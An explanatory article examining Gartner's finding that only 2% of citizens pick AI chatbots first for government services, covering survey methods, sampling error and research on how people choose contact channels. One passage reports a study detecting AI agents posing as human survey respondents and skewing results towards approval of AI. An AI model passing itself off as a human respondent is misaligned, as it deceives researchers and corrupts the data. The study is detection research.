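# Gartner's finding that 2% of citizens choose AI chatbots first for government services

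## What did Gartner find?

In February 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner reported that only 2% of citizens choose an AI chatbot first when they want to reach government services. In the same report, however, 46% of government chief information officers believed that conversational AI, which includes chatbots, will play a critical or significant role in future digital services. These executives are responsible for their organisations' information technology, so they usually have a large say in whether an agency gets a chatbot.

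Gartner drew the figures from two surveys it ran in 2025, one of citizens in ten countries and one of government staff. Only Gartner's clients can read the report, and the firm seems not to have issued a press release about it, so this account of the findings relies on a summary in the Australian trade publication IDM, *AI Chatbots Must Earn Citizen Trust*. The summary is undated and omits the wording of the survey questions and the ways of reaching government that the other 98% preferred. By 29 January 2026 Gartner had also recorded a webinar, *Citizen Experience Trends and Predictions* (2026), on what appear to be the same surveys. Gartner wrote in the announcement that some of the results had surprised its own analysts.

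### Gartner and its customers

Gartner, based in Stamford, Connecticut, sells research and advice to organisations, mostly about technology. Its revenue in 2025 was $6.5 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About $5.1 billion came from its Insights segment, essentially a subscription business, which had 13,300 client enterprises at the end of the year. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million.

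According to Gartner's *Form 10-K* for 2024, the annual filing that American listed companies make to their regulator, a subscription gives individual users at a client organisation access to Gartner's published research and the analysts who write it, normally for at least twelve months. A CIO who subscribes can read a report on chatbots and then talk to its author. People without a subscription can read only parts of the research. For example, the public page for another report by Lacheca, the analyst who wrote the chatbot study, gives a few key findings and tells clients to log in for the entire document.

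Governments accounted for about $1.0 billion of Gartner's outstanding contracts at the end of 2025, down from about $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to company risk disclosures reproduced by the financial-data site TipRanks in *Gartner (IT) Risk Analysis*. Gartner offers public-sector leaders sessions with its analysts, reviews of their documents and proposals, and guidance from former government officials. It sells to technology vendors as well as to buyers. Vendors made up a little under a quarter of its contract value, its measure of subscriptions in force, according to its shareholder letter for 2024.

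Gartner describes its research as independent and objective, but its mix of customers gives it an interest in executives continuing to want advice about AI. In 2025 it moved resources towards the topics in highest demand, AI above all. That interest probably didn't push the 2% figure down, since a low number is unlikely to please companies that sell chatbots to governments. It could more easily have shaped the framing. IDM's summary presents low demand as an obstacle that careful planning can overcome, and Gartner helps its clients plan. This is so common in advisory research that I don't think it counts against the figures, but it is a reason to read the interpretation separately from them.

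### Channels, chatbots and conversational AI

A channel is a way of reaching a government body, such as its website, phone line, office, email or chatbot. Most bodies run several, and people move between them. For example, someone who can't find the right form on the website may phone instead. A person's first-choice channel is the one they say they would use before any other. Because each person has only one, very few people may choose a channel first even if many use it.

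A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in conversation. Gartner's wider term, conversational AI, also includes voice assistants. In an older article, *Conversational AI in government*, Lacheca used the term for chatbots, virtual assistants and messaging-based applications. In IDM's summary, the 2% refers to AI chatbots and the 46% to conversational AI, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same tools. Lacheca treats them as roughly the same, and his comment on the citizens' answers is about conversational AI channels in general.

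The bigger difference is between two generations of chatbot. In a rule-based chatbot, staff write the answers in advance, and the program matches each question to one of them by looking for keywords or similarity to sample questions. Suppose a woman has just moved house, her driving licence has already expired, and she asks whether she can renew it online. A rule-based chatbot may pick up "renew" and "licence" and return the standard paragraph on renewals, which covers neither the move nor the expiry. If it finds no match, it can ask her to rephrase, show a menu or pass her to a member of staff. A chatbot built on a language model, an AI system that writes text in response to text, composes a new reply to her specific question. It can address the move and the expiry together, ask when the licence ran out and keep track of her answer. But because no official wrote or approved the reply beforehand,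 it may be wrong in ways that nobody at the agency foresaw.

IDM reports that governments have run the older kind of chatbot for more than a decade, with mixed results. Gartner's analysts encouraged governments to use them. One wrote in TahawulTech, a technology news site, that government CIOs could easily use conversational agents like Siri and Alexa for citizen services. In *Keep citizens happy with a superior conversational channel*, Lacheca (2019) wrote that governments were prioritizing conversational channels under constant pressure to improve their services. Gartner (2021) found that chatbots and conversational agents were the most widely adopted form of AI in government.

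Although agencies adopted traditional chatbots, citizens often think poorly of them. The summary of the 2026 report attributes this to outdated technology and poor implementation, and adds that these chatbots frequently need a lot of staff time to deal with the cases they pass on. Respondents to Gartner's 2025 survey could have been thinking of a menu of canned answers from 2018 or a system built on a recent language model. IDM doesn't break the results down by type of chatbot, and most respondents probably couldn't have said which type they had in mind. The 2% figure may therefore partly reflect opinions of software that agencies are already replacing.

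### How many had used one, and would they go back?

Gartner also found that 57% of the citizens had never used a government conversational assistant. Among those who had, 25% were unwilling or only slightly willing to use one again.

The second percentage applies only to users. If 57% of respondents had never used a government assistant, at most 43% had. A quarter of those users, or about 11% of all respondents, had little or no wish to use one again. The other three quarters, about 32% of all respondents, chose neither of the two least enthusiastic answers, but the published figures don't show how keen they were to use one again.

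Lack of experience must explain part of why so few people choose a chatbot first, since 57% have never tried one, but it cannot explain all of it. Even if everyone in the 2% had used a government assistant, they would make up less than 5% of the 43% who have (2 divided by 43). The rest of that group would still go somewhere else first. This assumes that Gartner took both percentages from the same respondents, which IDM's wording suggests but doesn't confirm.

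Someone can be willing to use a chatbot again and still never start with one. A man who checks a recycling centre's opening hours through a council chatbot may be content with the answer, but may still ring the council about his housing benefit. Being someone's first choice is a higher bar than being used again, because the person has to prefer the chatbot to every other channel they know.

### Why Lacheca expects preferences to change

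Dean Lacheca belongs to a Gartner team that advises public-sector CIOs and technology leaders. According to his Gartner profile, *Dean Lacheca*, he previously worked in and around the public sector for more than 20 years, including 11 at WorkCover Queensland, a government-owned insurer that compensates injured workers, where he was head of digital services.

He accepts that citizens do not currently think of conversational AI first when they deal with government, but he told IDM's readers that this "is likely to change as they become more common across all industries". On this view, people who get used to settling a billing question or changing a flight through an assistant will come to expect the same from a tax office, and will try its assistant sooner than they would today.

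An earlier Gartner finding about government staff is consistent with this. In its 2021 survey, 53% of government employees who had worked with AI believed that it gave them insights to do their job better, compared with 34% of those who had not used it. It is unclear whether using AI improved their opinion of it, since employees who already liked the technology may have been quicker to take it up. A tool for office work is also very different from a chatbot that determines how soon a parent gets an answer about a school place.

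The figures on experience are some evidence against the habit argument, at least in its simple form. If exposure were enough, people who had already used a government assistant should have been much more likely to put it first, but at most one in twenty did. Lacheca could fairly reply that the chatbots they had used were mostly bad. He qualifies his forecast by saying that a citizen's first experience with a government assistant will significantly influence their willingness to use the channel later, so wider use could just as well put people off chatbots if the early ones disappoint.

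He has also long expected demand to grow. In the older article, Lacheca wrote that citizens increasingly expected to be able to reach government services through conversational applications. The 2% figure seems at odds with that, although people can expect a chatbot to be available without wanting to start with it. Testing his view would require asking similar people the same question a few years apart. IDM's summary gives only one figure, from 2025, so the published findings show that the level is low but not whether it is rising.

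### Four risks that hold agencies back

Gartner also lists four risks that deter governments from adopting conversational AI. These are agencies' concerns and do not explain why only 2% of citizens choose chatbots first. The summary does not report the reasons citizens gave for preferring other channels.

The first problem is that language models sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are untrue, which the industry calls hallucinations. In a shop, this might mean a wrong delivery date, but in a benefits office a claimant might miss a deadline or never apply for money she is legally entitled to. Rule-based chatbots can also be wrong, usually because nobody updated the text, but staff can find the faulty sentence and correct it for everyone.

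Agencies also worry that an assistant might expose sensitive personal data by accident. People have to give government details of their income, health, children and immigration status, and some will type these into a chat window even if the agency doesn't ask for them. Citizens express a similar concern about their data. Gartner (2025) found in a survey of Americans that 61% rated secure data handling as extremely important for digital government services, while net trust in the government's handling of personal data was 41%. The survey also found that 54% said transparency about the use of their data influenced how comfortable they were with such services. Those answers concern digital services in general, including websites and online accounts, so they do not explain why a chatbot in particular would come last.

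Disruption to workflows is the vaguest item, and IDM gives no example of it. A chatbot might pass difficult enquiries to staff without the details the citizen has already typed in, so an official has to ask an annoyed citizen for them again. It might also tell people to send in the wrong form, which back-office staff would have to correct weeks later.

The last risk is that unprofessional replies damage an agency's reputation. A rude or absurd answer from a government chatbot can be in the news the same day, with the agency's name attached. Gartner (2024) had already said in March 2024 that fear of public failure and a lack of community trust in government use of generative AI (the kind that produces new text or images) would slow its spread in services for citizens. An agency with that fear has the safer option of giving the tools to its own staff before offering them to the public.

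## What do the 2% and 46% measure, and how precise are they?

The 2% comes from a survey of citizens, and the 46% from a much smaller survey of people who work in government. Gartner asked the citizens what they prefer now and the officials what they expect later, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless.

### The two surveys

Gartner's Citizen Experience Survey covered adults who had dealt with government services in the previous 12 months. According to IDM, they lived in the United States, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Norway, France and Spain. IDM gives no sample size, but Gartner mentions more than 4,000 citizens in its webinar announcement.

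Of these, 1,576 were probably American. In December 2025, Gartner published a survey on data security with that number of US respondents, conducted from July to September. The release doesn't name the survey, but it covers the same subject and quotes Mike Shevlin, the analyst who hosted the webinar. If this was the US part of the Citizen Experience Survey, Americans made up almost 40% of the sample, and the other nine countries averaged about 270 respondents each.

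For the Transition to Digital Government Survey, Gartner questioned 138 people in government between July and September 2025. They came from North America, Asia/Pacific and the combined region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Gartner screened them for involvement in adopting digital solutions.

The officials came from a wider area than the citizens. Citizens had to live in one of the ten listed countries, while an official in the Singaporean or Kenyan government, for example, could have qualified. Some officials may therefore have had services in mind that none of the surveyed citizens use.

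### Were the 138 all CIOs?

IDM attributes the 46% to "government CIOs", but when describing the method it mentions only "government respondents". In a March release that evidently draws on the same survey, Gartner (2026) also refers to 138 "respondents from government organizations worldwide". The respondents may not all be CIOs, since a person involved in adopting digital tools could instead run a contact centre or manage a software project.

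Gartner (2025) reported 2,501 respondents to its separate annual survey of CIOs and technology executives, including 284 government CIOs outside the United States. Gartner (2018), which included comments by Lacheca, reported results from a broader group of 372 "digital decision makers", 60 of whom worked in government. The screening in 2025 sounds closer to that broader group than to a list of CIOs.

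The simplest explanation is that Gartner uses "CIOs" as shorthand for everyone in the survey, since CIOs are the readers it is advising. The 46% would then describe a mixed group of technology leaders and managers. If it covers only the CIOs, it is based on fewer people. For example, if half the sample (69 people) were CIOs, 46% would be about 32 people.

The screening probably affects the 46% more than the job titles do. People who help bring in digital tools are likely to think such tools matter, so a survey of all government staff might well have produced a lower figure.

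### Sampling error

Even if Gartner had drawn both samples at random and everyone had answered, chance would make the results differ a little from those for the whole population. Statisticians measure this with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. In about 95% of random samples, the result falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share.

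Of the 138 officials surveyed, 46% expected conversational AI to play a critical or significant role. The standard error is about 4.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 38% to 54%. Because this range includes 50%, the survey doesn't show whether most such officials hold this view. In the sample itself, a small majority chose neither "critical" nor "significant". Each respondent accounts for about 0.7 percentage points, so a few different answers would change the headline figure.

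If 2% of about 4,000 citizens chose chatbots first, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. This range treats 2% as exact, but Gartner may have rounded it from anything between 1.5% and 2.5%, or 60 to 100 people. Allowing for both rounding and chance widens the range to about 1.1% to 3.0%.

The samples give much less precise estimates when divided by region or country. The table below shows the published figures and two hypothetical ones for a region or country that matches the overall result.

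| Result | Respondents | People giving the answer | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% of all officials | 138 | about 63 | 38% to 54% |
| 46% of officials in one region, if the three were equal in size | 46 | about 21 | 32% to 60% |
| 2% of all citizens | 4,000 | about 80 | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| 2% of citizens in an average country outside the US | 270 | about 5 | 0.9% to 4.5% |

The last range uses Wilson's method because the simple formula works badly with so few people. With about 270 respondents in each country, Gartner could hardly tell whether Swedes are twice as likely as Spaniards to choose chatbots first.

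### What the ranges leave out

These ranges cover only random sampling error. They would be right if Gartner had picked people at random, but it has not said publicly how it found them.

Gartner recruited some respondents to its 2020 CIO survey from Executive Programs, its paid service for senior executives, along with other CIOs (Gartner, 2020). If it recruited the 138 respondents in a similar way, the sample may lean towards organisations that follow its advice. Gartner had been recommending conversational channels to governments for years.

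Gartner most likely surveyed the citizens through online panels, the usual way for a company to reach thousands of people in ten countries quickly. People sign up to such panels themselves and earn small rewards for completing surveys. Nobody knows how likely any given adult was to be in the sample, so the formula for sampling error has no firm basis. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, therefore restricts its use. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026), researchers who did not select people at random may give a measure of precision only if they explain the statistical model behind it. *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), a talk by the pollster Langer at AAPOR's conference, quotes the association's earlier guidance that a margin of sampling error for such a sample is "misleading". The ranges above are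 best read as the minimum uncertainty in the figures.

Online panels also leave out people who are not online. A brief on such samples from the US government's Office of Planning, Research and Evaluation (OPRE, 2024) cited a Pew estimate that 5% of American adults do not use the internet. Even if none of those adults would choose a chatbot first, including them would lower the 2% only to 1.9%.

Careless and dishonest respondents are a bigger problem for a figure as small as 2%. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* describes people who rush through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully, and warns that they cause especially large errors on rare attitudes and behaviours. If 10% of respondents picked at random from a list of eight channels, they would add 1.25 percentage points to the chatbot's share. The other 90% would account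 for only 0.75 points, so the true share among people answering properly would be about 0.8%.

Some respondents may have been AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that distinguish humans from AI agents in surveys. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% to 41%, although some of those failures could have been humans looking up or pasting in answers. Respondents who failed were more approving of using AI to complete surveys, and their answers noticeably raised average approval on the worst platform. Similar respondents might also favour AI chatbots. However, Gartner ran its survey in 2025, when such agents were newer and probably less common, and it may have used a platform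 that screens them out well.

A 2024 survey by the polling firm YouGov suggested that churchgoing had risen among Generation Z. Langer recounted that the firm later found fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result by a few percentage points. An error of that size would hardly change the meaning of the 46%, but it is larger than the entire 2%.

Weighting, which adjusts how much each group counts, could raise or lower the 2%. If Americans were almost 40% of the sample, the 2% could be an average of 1% in the United States and 2.7% elsewhere. Giving all ten countries equal weight would then raise it to about 2.5%. Gartner may have weighted by population, by country or not at all.

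None of this makes a true share of 10% or 20% likely. Random answers and missing offline users would both make the published figure too high. Reweighting would usually change it by a fraction of a percentage point, while asking a different question could change it far more.

### What a first-choice question leaves out

A first-choice question records one channel per person and nothing about the rest of their preferences. Imagine ten people who rank four ways of contacting their council:

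| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Phone | Chatbot | Website | Office |
| 3 | Website | Chatbot | Phone | Office |
| 3 | Office | Chatbot | Phone | Website |

If the council asks only for first choices, 40% choose the phone, 30% the website, 30% the office, and none the chatbot. But six of the ten prefer the chatbot to the phone, seven prefer it to the website, and seven prefer it to the office, so it would win a two-way vote against any of them. On the night when the phone line is closed, four of the ten would use the chatbot.

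The result would also be zero if all ten people ranked the chatbot last. To tell the two situations apart, the council would need to ask for a full ranking, or at least each person's top three. Gartner sometimes asks for the top three. In its March 2026 release, it reports that 50% of government respondents named improved citizen experience as one of their top three priorities. The share who put it first could be far lower than 50%, and can't be higher.

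Gartner's figures on experience suggest that not everyone ranks chatbots last. In a sample of 4,000, about 1,720 people would have used a government assistant, and 430 of them would have little or no wish to use one again. Even if all of the 80 or so people who put a chatbot first were past users, roughly 1,210 users, or 70%, would be more than slightly willing to use an assistant again but would still start with something else.

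Other questions about chatbots produce very different numbers. In a separate survey of company customers, Gartner (2026) found that 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. More people can be willing to use a chatbot than choose it first, because a respondent can say yes to several channels. In its December 2025 release, Gartner described citizens as open to using advanced digital assistants, which can be true even if almost none of them want to start there.

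### A preference and a forecast

The 2% is the share of citizens whose first choice for government services today is an AI chatbot, after years of mostly rule-based chatbots. The 46% is the share of officials who expect conversational AI to matter in services that do not exist yet. Both figures can be accurate, just as a bank's customers in the 1990s could have overwhelmingly preferred the branch while its managers correctly expected the internet to become critical.

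The word "role" is also broad. IDM notes that governments have used chatbots as part of multichannel strategies, in which chatbots handle only some enquiries. In a 2019 forecast about government chatbots, Lacheca counted interactions that people completed "at least in part" through a conversational channel. An official who also counts partial use could call conversational AI significant without expecting anyone to choose it first.

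Gartner has given companies similar advice. The researcher Keith McIntosh recommended generative AI that complements phone contact rather than replacing it, in *Gartner Survey Finds 60% of Customer Service Agents Fail to Promote Self-Service*, a Gartner release reposted by SalesTechStar. Suppose a woman rings the tax office about a late refund. A voice assistant answers, checks her identity, finds the payment and passes her to an official who already has the details on screen. If Gartner asked for her first-choice channel, she would say the phone and be counted in the 98%, even though the tax office's CIO might consider the assistant critical.

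The 2% and 46% would conflict if officials expected citizens to seek out chatbots on their own soon. Gartner's published question, as IDM paraphrases it, doesn't specify a date for "future" or how people would reach the assistant. The 46% also combines two answers, "critical" and "significant". If 5% said "critical" and 41% said "significant", officials would seem much less committed than if those shares were reversed.

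### What Gartner has not published

Under AAPOR's code, when researchers release results to the public or a client, they should disclose the exact wording of their questions and answer options, how they recruited people, any quotas and weighting, and their checks on data quality. Gartner may therefore have given its subscribers some of this, but the public information covers little more than the population, the approximate sample sizes and the dates.

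The full ranking of channels is the most useful missing information. Without it, readers can't tell whether the other 98% mostly chose websites, which are also digital, or mostly wanted to speak to someone. A survey in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025) ranks channels for contacting the US federal government. Phone came first with 43%, followed by email with 25% and online chat with 17%, while social media got 1%.

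The 17% for online chat doesn't contradict Gartner's 2%, because people can chat online with a member of staff as well as with a program. The 2% also depends on which answer options Gartner offered. If it listed live chat and AI chatbots separately, people who like typing their questions could have picked live chat. If it listed voice assistants separately too, the total for conversational AI would be higher than 2%.

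Results by age would help agencies that serve mainly students or mainly pensioners. In the American survey, 49% of people aged 65 or over preferred the phone, only six points above the figure for all respondents. Gartner could probably produce a reasonable breakdown by age from 4,000 respondents, though its figures for most individual countries would be imprecise.

Gartner's figures might change most if they were broken down by task. In Think Digital Partners' *People still want a human touch amid public sector's AI push* (2026), email was the most popular channel for simple matters such as changing account details or checking on a delivery, preferred by 48% of respondents, while the phone was favoured for complex enquiries. If Gartner asked about government services in general, someone who would use a chatbot for simple matters and the phone for complex ones had to pick a single channel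 for both.

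## Why do people turn to other channels first?

Citizens were slow to take up new channels long before chatbots. At the end of the 1990s, many governments expected the internet to replace much of the work of phone lines and front desks, but a few years later people were still phoning and visiting in large numbers. Researchers began to study how people choose a channel when they have a question for the government, and much of what they learned applies to chatbots too.

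### Habit and deliberate choice

For *Channel Choice Determinants* (2007), Pieterson and van Dijk interviewed 18 Dutch adults individually and others in five groups of seven to nine. They asked the participants, who were aged 18 to 82, which channels they had used to contact government bodies and why, then sorted the reasons into six categories.

| Group of reasons | Example from the interviews |
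|---|---|
| Habit | A man reaches for the phone before looking online, partly because he always did so at work |
| Features of the channel | The internet is quick to reach, but finding an answer there can take longer than a call |
| Features of the task | Someone with a complicated problem makes an appointment and goes in person |
| Situation | The phone line is closed on Saturdays, so the website is the only option |
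| Past experience | Staff once helped a caller very well, so now she always phones |
| Personal characteristics | One person likes the anonymity of the internet, while another enjoys talking to people |

Pieterson and van Dijk concluded that people mostly choose a channel out of habit for routine matters, but consider which channel suits the matter when it is complex or ambiguous. Even people who say they "always" phone or go online do this, and some will visit the front desk or write a letter.

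The researchers used "complexity" to mean the number of connected steps in a task and "ambiguity" to mean the number of ways to interpret it. A building permit that needs nine attachments is complex, but the applicant may know exactly what to send. A one-line letter announcing a change to someone's entitlement is ambiguous because the recipient can't tell what has changed or whether to do anything. Some interviewees liked the internet for complex tasks because a website can present a lot of information in order. For ambiguous tasks, they wanted a person they could question. One of them said, "The site can only help you when 'it fits'."

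A good chatbot could make up for this weakness of websites. Pieterson and van Dijk discuss media richness theory, which ranks channels by how well they provide immediate feedback, personal attention and similar qualities. Face-to-face contact comes first, followed by the phone, email and websites. A chatbot built on a language model would probably rank above a website because it can ask what the letter said and respond to the answer, while a rule-based chatbot would rank barely higher than a website.

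But the interviewees also wanted certainty. One went to the front desk because he could not otherwise feel sure that he had arranged the matter. Another gave much more weight to a letter with an official's name on it than to a page printed from a website. A chatbot's reply has no official's name on it.

Some of the reasons in the study are out of date. One person phoned because the computer was upstairs and the phone was in the living room, which matters less now that people can call and go online from a smartphone. Interviews also can't show how often each reason determines which channel people choose, and Pieterson and van Dijk called for larger quantitative studies to measure this.

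### Anger, and several channels in a row

Several of the Dutch interviewees chose a channel by mood. One phoned whenever he was angry, and another described phoning as a way to take revenge when officials did something stupid. In *Facts and feelings*, Ebbers, Jansen and colleagues (2016) later tested a model that combined such influences with more calculated ones. They found that citizens don't always choose a channel rationally, and that the task, the person and the situation determine which considerations count most. They advised governments to think less about the ideal channel for each task and more about people's circumstances. Advertising a chatbot's speed may therefore not win over angry callers, who aren't necessarily looking for the quickest answer.

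People also use more than one channel for the same matter. Pew Research Center (2004) found that 22% of Americans who had contacted government had used a combination of means. Of these, 71% had used the phone, 49% the web and 40% email. Some of the Dutch interviewees had a fixed order, such as the internet first and then the phone, and one used the internet only to look up the phone number. People can also use two channels at once, for example by phoning an office with its website open to check that they have understood the page.

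People often change channels because the first one failed. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 8,439 Australians about government services in 2024. *Reimagining Public Services in the Age of AI* (Sisto, Darmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of those who failed to complete something online, 32% called the contact centre, 24% went to an office and 21% gave up. A chatbot could help some of these people before they call or give up, but it would be their second channel, so a question about first choices would not count it.

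### An address change and a disputed payment

Suppose a woman moves to a new flat and has to give the tax office her new address. She did this online the last time she moved, so she goes back to the website out of habit, logs in and fills in a short form, which takes three minutes. The page has a chatbot, but she would need it only if she couldn't find the form, and it would then give her a link. Even a chatbot that could update the record itself would save her only a few clicks.

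Two months later, the council writes that her housing benefit has stopped and that she must repay £900 because her partner lives with her. He moved out in the spring. She is angry, and afraid of missing the appeal deadline. She can't tell whether the council has the wrong date or is applying a rule she doesn't know. Because the problem is both complex and ambiguous, she phones the council instead of using its website.

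A chatbot could still be useful to her. Before the call, it could explain the terms in the letter, tell her the deadline and list the evidence to have ready. While she waits, a voice assistant could take her details. A week later, it could confirm that the council has received her documents. But most of all, she wants somebody to change the decision, and many government chatbots can't see her case. For example, *Chatbots as Part of Digital Government Service Provision*, by Abbas, Følstad and Bjørkli, describes Kommune-Kari, a chatbot available in about 100 Norwegian municipalities that gives general answers to anonymous users.

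The chatbot isn't her first choice in either case. For the address change she already has a channel that is just as fast, and for the benefit she needs a person with authority. The chatbot has a better chance of being chosen first for questions that are quick to ask but hard to look up. For example, she might want to know whether she'll lose her council tax discount for living alone if her adult son comes home for the summer. She might search the council's website for ten minutes without finding a page that covers it, and the question seems too small for half an hour in a phone queue. But people may not have many questions like this, and they can also type them into a search engine.

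The placement of chatbots also makes people less likely to choose them first. People reach Kommune-Kari through the municipality's website or a dedicated app, and anyone who finds a chatbot on a website has already chosen the website first.

### Which channels do people name?

None of the surveys below gives a separate figure for AI chatbots as a preferred channel, so they cannot confirm Gartner's 2%. They do show which other channels people prefer.

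The American figures from Contact Center Pipeline, where the phone leads with 43%, come from a survey by the customer-experience company InMoment. The company questioned more than 1,000 US residents from 4 to 6 April 2025, when cuts to federal staff were widely reported. One retired respondent worried about not being able to reach "a real person, not a chat bot", and news of the cuts may have made others keener on the phone too. The four published shares add up to 86% and don't include websites or office visits.

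In 2004, Pew Research Center found that 40% of Americans who had contacted government preferred the phone, 24% the web, 13% a visit, 11% email and 10% a letter. The phone's share was almost the same as in Gartner's survey 21 years later, after the arrival of smartphones and most online government services. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the close match is partly luck, but there is no sign that demand for the phone has collapsed.

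In Poland, Smalec (2025) surveyed 854 adults online between June and September 2025 about contacting their municipality, for *Citizens in Dialogue with Local Government*. Visiting the office was the most common answer, named by 54%, while 42% named the phone, 28% email and 19% ePUAP, the national platform for online services. Respondents could apparently give more than one answer, but few mentioned online chat. All the respondents used the internet, so the office might have had an even larger share in a survey that included people who are offline.

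These respondents were open to digital services, though. When Smalec asked what should be fully available online first, 63% named submitting and processing applications, and 43% chose checking on a case. Many of the people who like to visit the office evidently also want to do their paperwork from home. Respondents saw a chatbot mainly as a way to get basic information, such as opening hours, or updates on a case. About a third had no interest in using one, and even more rejected an automated voice line.

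The best evidence that preferences depend on the task comes from the UK. CCMA's *Beyond Demographics* (2026) is the original source of the finding that Britons favour email for simple matters. CCMA, a membership body for contact centres, surveyed 2,000 adults online in February 2026 and asked which channels they would be happy to use for customer service in general. Respondents could pick any number of channels.

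| Channel | Simple query | Complex query | Urgent query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Email | 48% | 39% | 21% |
| In person | 25% | 33% | 26% |
| Contact form on a website | 36% | 24% | 14% |
| Web chat | 33% | 21% | 18% |

CCMA's examples were a password change for a simple query, a warranty claim for a complex one and a broken boiler for an urgent one. Web chat, which may be with a person or a program, ranks fourth for simple queries and loses almost half its support for urgent ones. Respondents were also happy to use fewer channels when a query was urgent. Adding up the shares for all ten channels in the survey gives an average of about 2.7 channels per respondent for a simple query and 1.9 for an urgent one.

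The preference for human contact varies by public service. CCMA found that 65% of respondents wanted more human contact with healthcare services, 52% with central government and 39% with local councils. Only 13% wanted more online contact with central government.

CCMA's *Voice of the Contact Centre Consumer* (2026), which seems to draw on the same survey, shows that people's willingness to do without help varied more by task than by age. Of all respondents, 60% were happy to open an account or place an order without help, but only 35% would handle a complaint that way and 33% a question about a bill. Exactly 60% of each age group would open an account or place an order unaided, and the groups differed by at most 12 points on any type of query. An agency that expects chatbot use to grow as older citizens die is probably overestimating the effect of age.

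Since 2024, willingness to do without help has also risen by 14 points for routine servicing and technical support, but fallen by four points for complaints. As people get more used to digital service, they seem to accept it for more simple tasks but still want a person when something has gone wrong.

Accenture's own survey has the widest reach, having covered 7,250 regular users of government services in 14 countries, including the United States, Japan and Saudi Arabia, in March and April 2025. Sisto and colleagues report that the most common channels are still websites, email, phone and visits, and that preferences have barely changed since 2022, although they give no percentages for individual channels. The 2022 survey covered only ten countries, so the comparison is rough. Meanwhile, 78% of the public service workers surveyed said their agencies offered more digital channels than two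 years before. Evidently, adding channels isn't enough to get many people to use them.

### Is distrust the reason?

People can distrust the government, how it handles data, or the chatbot itself. The first two would also lead them to avoid an agency's online form or phone line to much the same degree, so only distrust of the chatbot could explain why fewer people choose it first.

In American findings on data handling that Gartner published in December 2025, 56% of respondents said trust in the government's security measures influenced their comfort with sharing personal data, and 44% rated it as extremely important to understand how the government will use their data. These findings aren't specific to chatbots. Gartner analyst Mike Shevlin concluded that citizens put security and transparency ahead of a seamless experience. That may well be true, but respondents could call security extremely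 important without giving up any convenience. Gartner would have stronger evidence if it had made people choose, for example, between a secure service with three login steps and a quicker one with weaker protection.

Accenture's respondents could name several problems with digital government services. The most common was difficulty finding their way around websites, which 49% named. Forty-three percent cited mistrust of technology or concerns about privacy and security, and the same share preferred dealing with someone in person. Sisto and colleagues also found that only 47% trusted their government to use AI responsibly. That is a closer measure of distrust of chatbots, but it covers every use of AI, including decisions about who gets a benefit.

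Smalec asked directly about new communication tools, including chatbots. The most common concerns were the security of personal data (46%) and the quality and accuracy of answers (42%), while 25% feared losing contact with an official when they had a problem. Doubts about accuracy give people a reason to prefer the phone, whatever their opinion of the government. But these figures don't show which concerns change what people do.

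### The Estonian experiment

Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, measured several kinds of trust and compared each with people's intention to use a chatbot. They surveyed 1,058 members of an online panel in Estonia in July and August 2024. Estonians are used to digital government, and the state is developing a network of chatbots called Bürokratt.

Each participant read two short invented stories. In one, Keith asks Bürokratt how to renew his passport. In the other, Elise has had a cough and trouble breathing for several days, and Bürokratt finds her a lung specialist and books an appointment. The researchers randomly varied how much information the chatbot asked for and whether it gave an explanation. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including one about whether they would have used Bürokratt as their "primary choice" in the same situation. Average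 intention to use it was 3.7 in both stories, slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4.

The table shows how intention changed with each factor when the others stayed the same. For the first four factors, the figure is the change in intention for each extra point on the seven-point scale. For the last two, it is the difference between people who read different versions of the story. The brackets give 95% ranges based on the published standard errors.

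| Factor | Passport information | Medical appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.24) |
| Trust in technology | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) |
| Privacy concerns | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Trust in government | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| Chatbot asks for more information | −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.03) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
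| Chatbot gives an explanation | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.14) | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.19) |

People who saw the chatbot as useful or trusted technology were clearly more likely to say they would use it, while trust in government had no statistically significant link to intended use. Alishani and Homburg also concluded that privacy concerns matter when a chatbot provides a service but not when it only gives information. The evidence for that difference is thin, because the two estimates, −0.04 and −0.06, are almost the same and only one is statistically significant. Even in the medical story, someone with the strongest possible privacy concerns would score only about a third of a point lower on intended use than someone with none. Most participants were fairly worried about privacy, averaging about 5 out of 7, but this made little difference to whether they said they would use the chatbot.

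The strong results also need some care, because the measures of trust and usefulness overlap so much. The researchers measured "trust in technology" by asking whether Bürokratt would give accurate suggestions and the necessary help, and usefulness by asking whether it would make the task easier and quicker. Someone who thinks Bürokratt works well will agree with all of these statements, and will probably say that they would use it too. So the results mostly show that people intend to use a chatbot if they expect it to do the job. I wouldn't read much into usefulness dominating in one story and trust in the other.

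Only the last two rows of the table come from random assignment, so only they can show cause and effect, and neither detail had a clear effect. But the explanations were slight. In the medical story, the chatbot added only that pulmonologists treat respiratory diseases, which most people could have guessed from the context. An explanation of why a chatbot had refused someone a benefit might matter far more.

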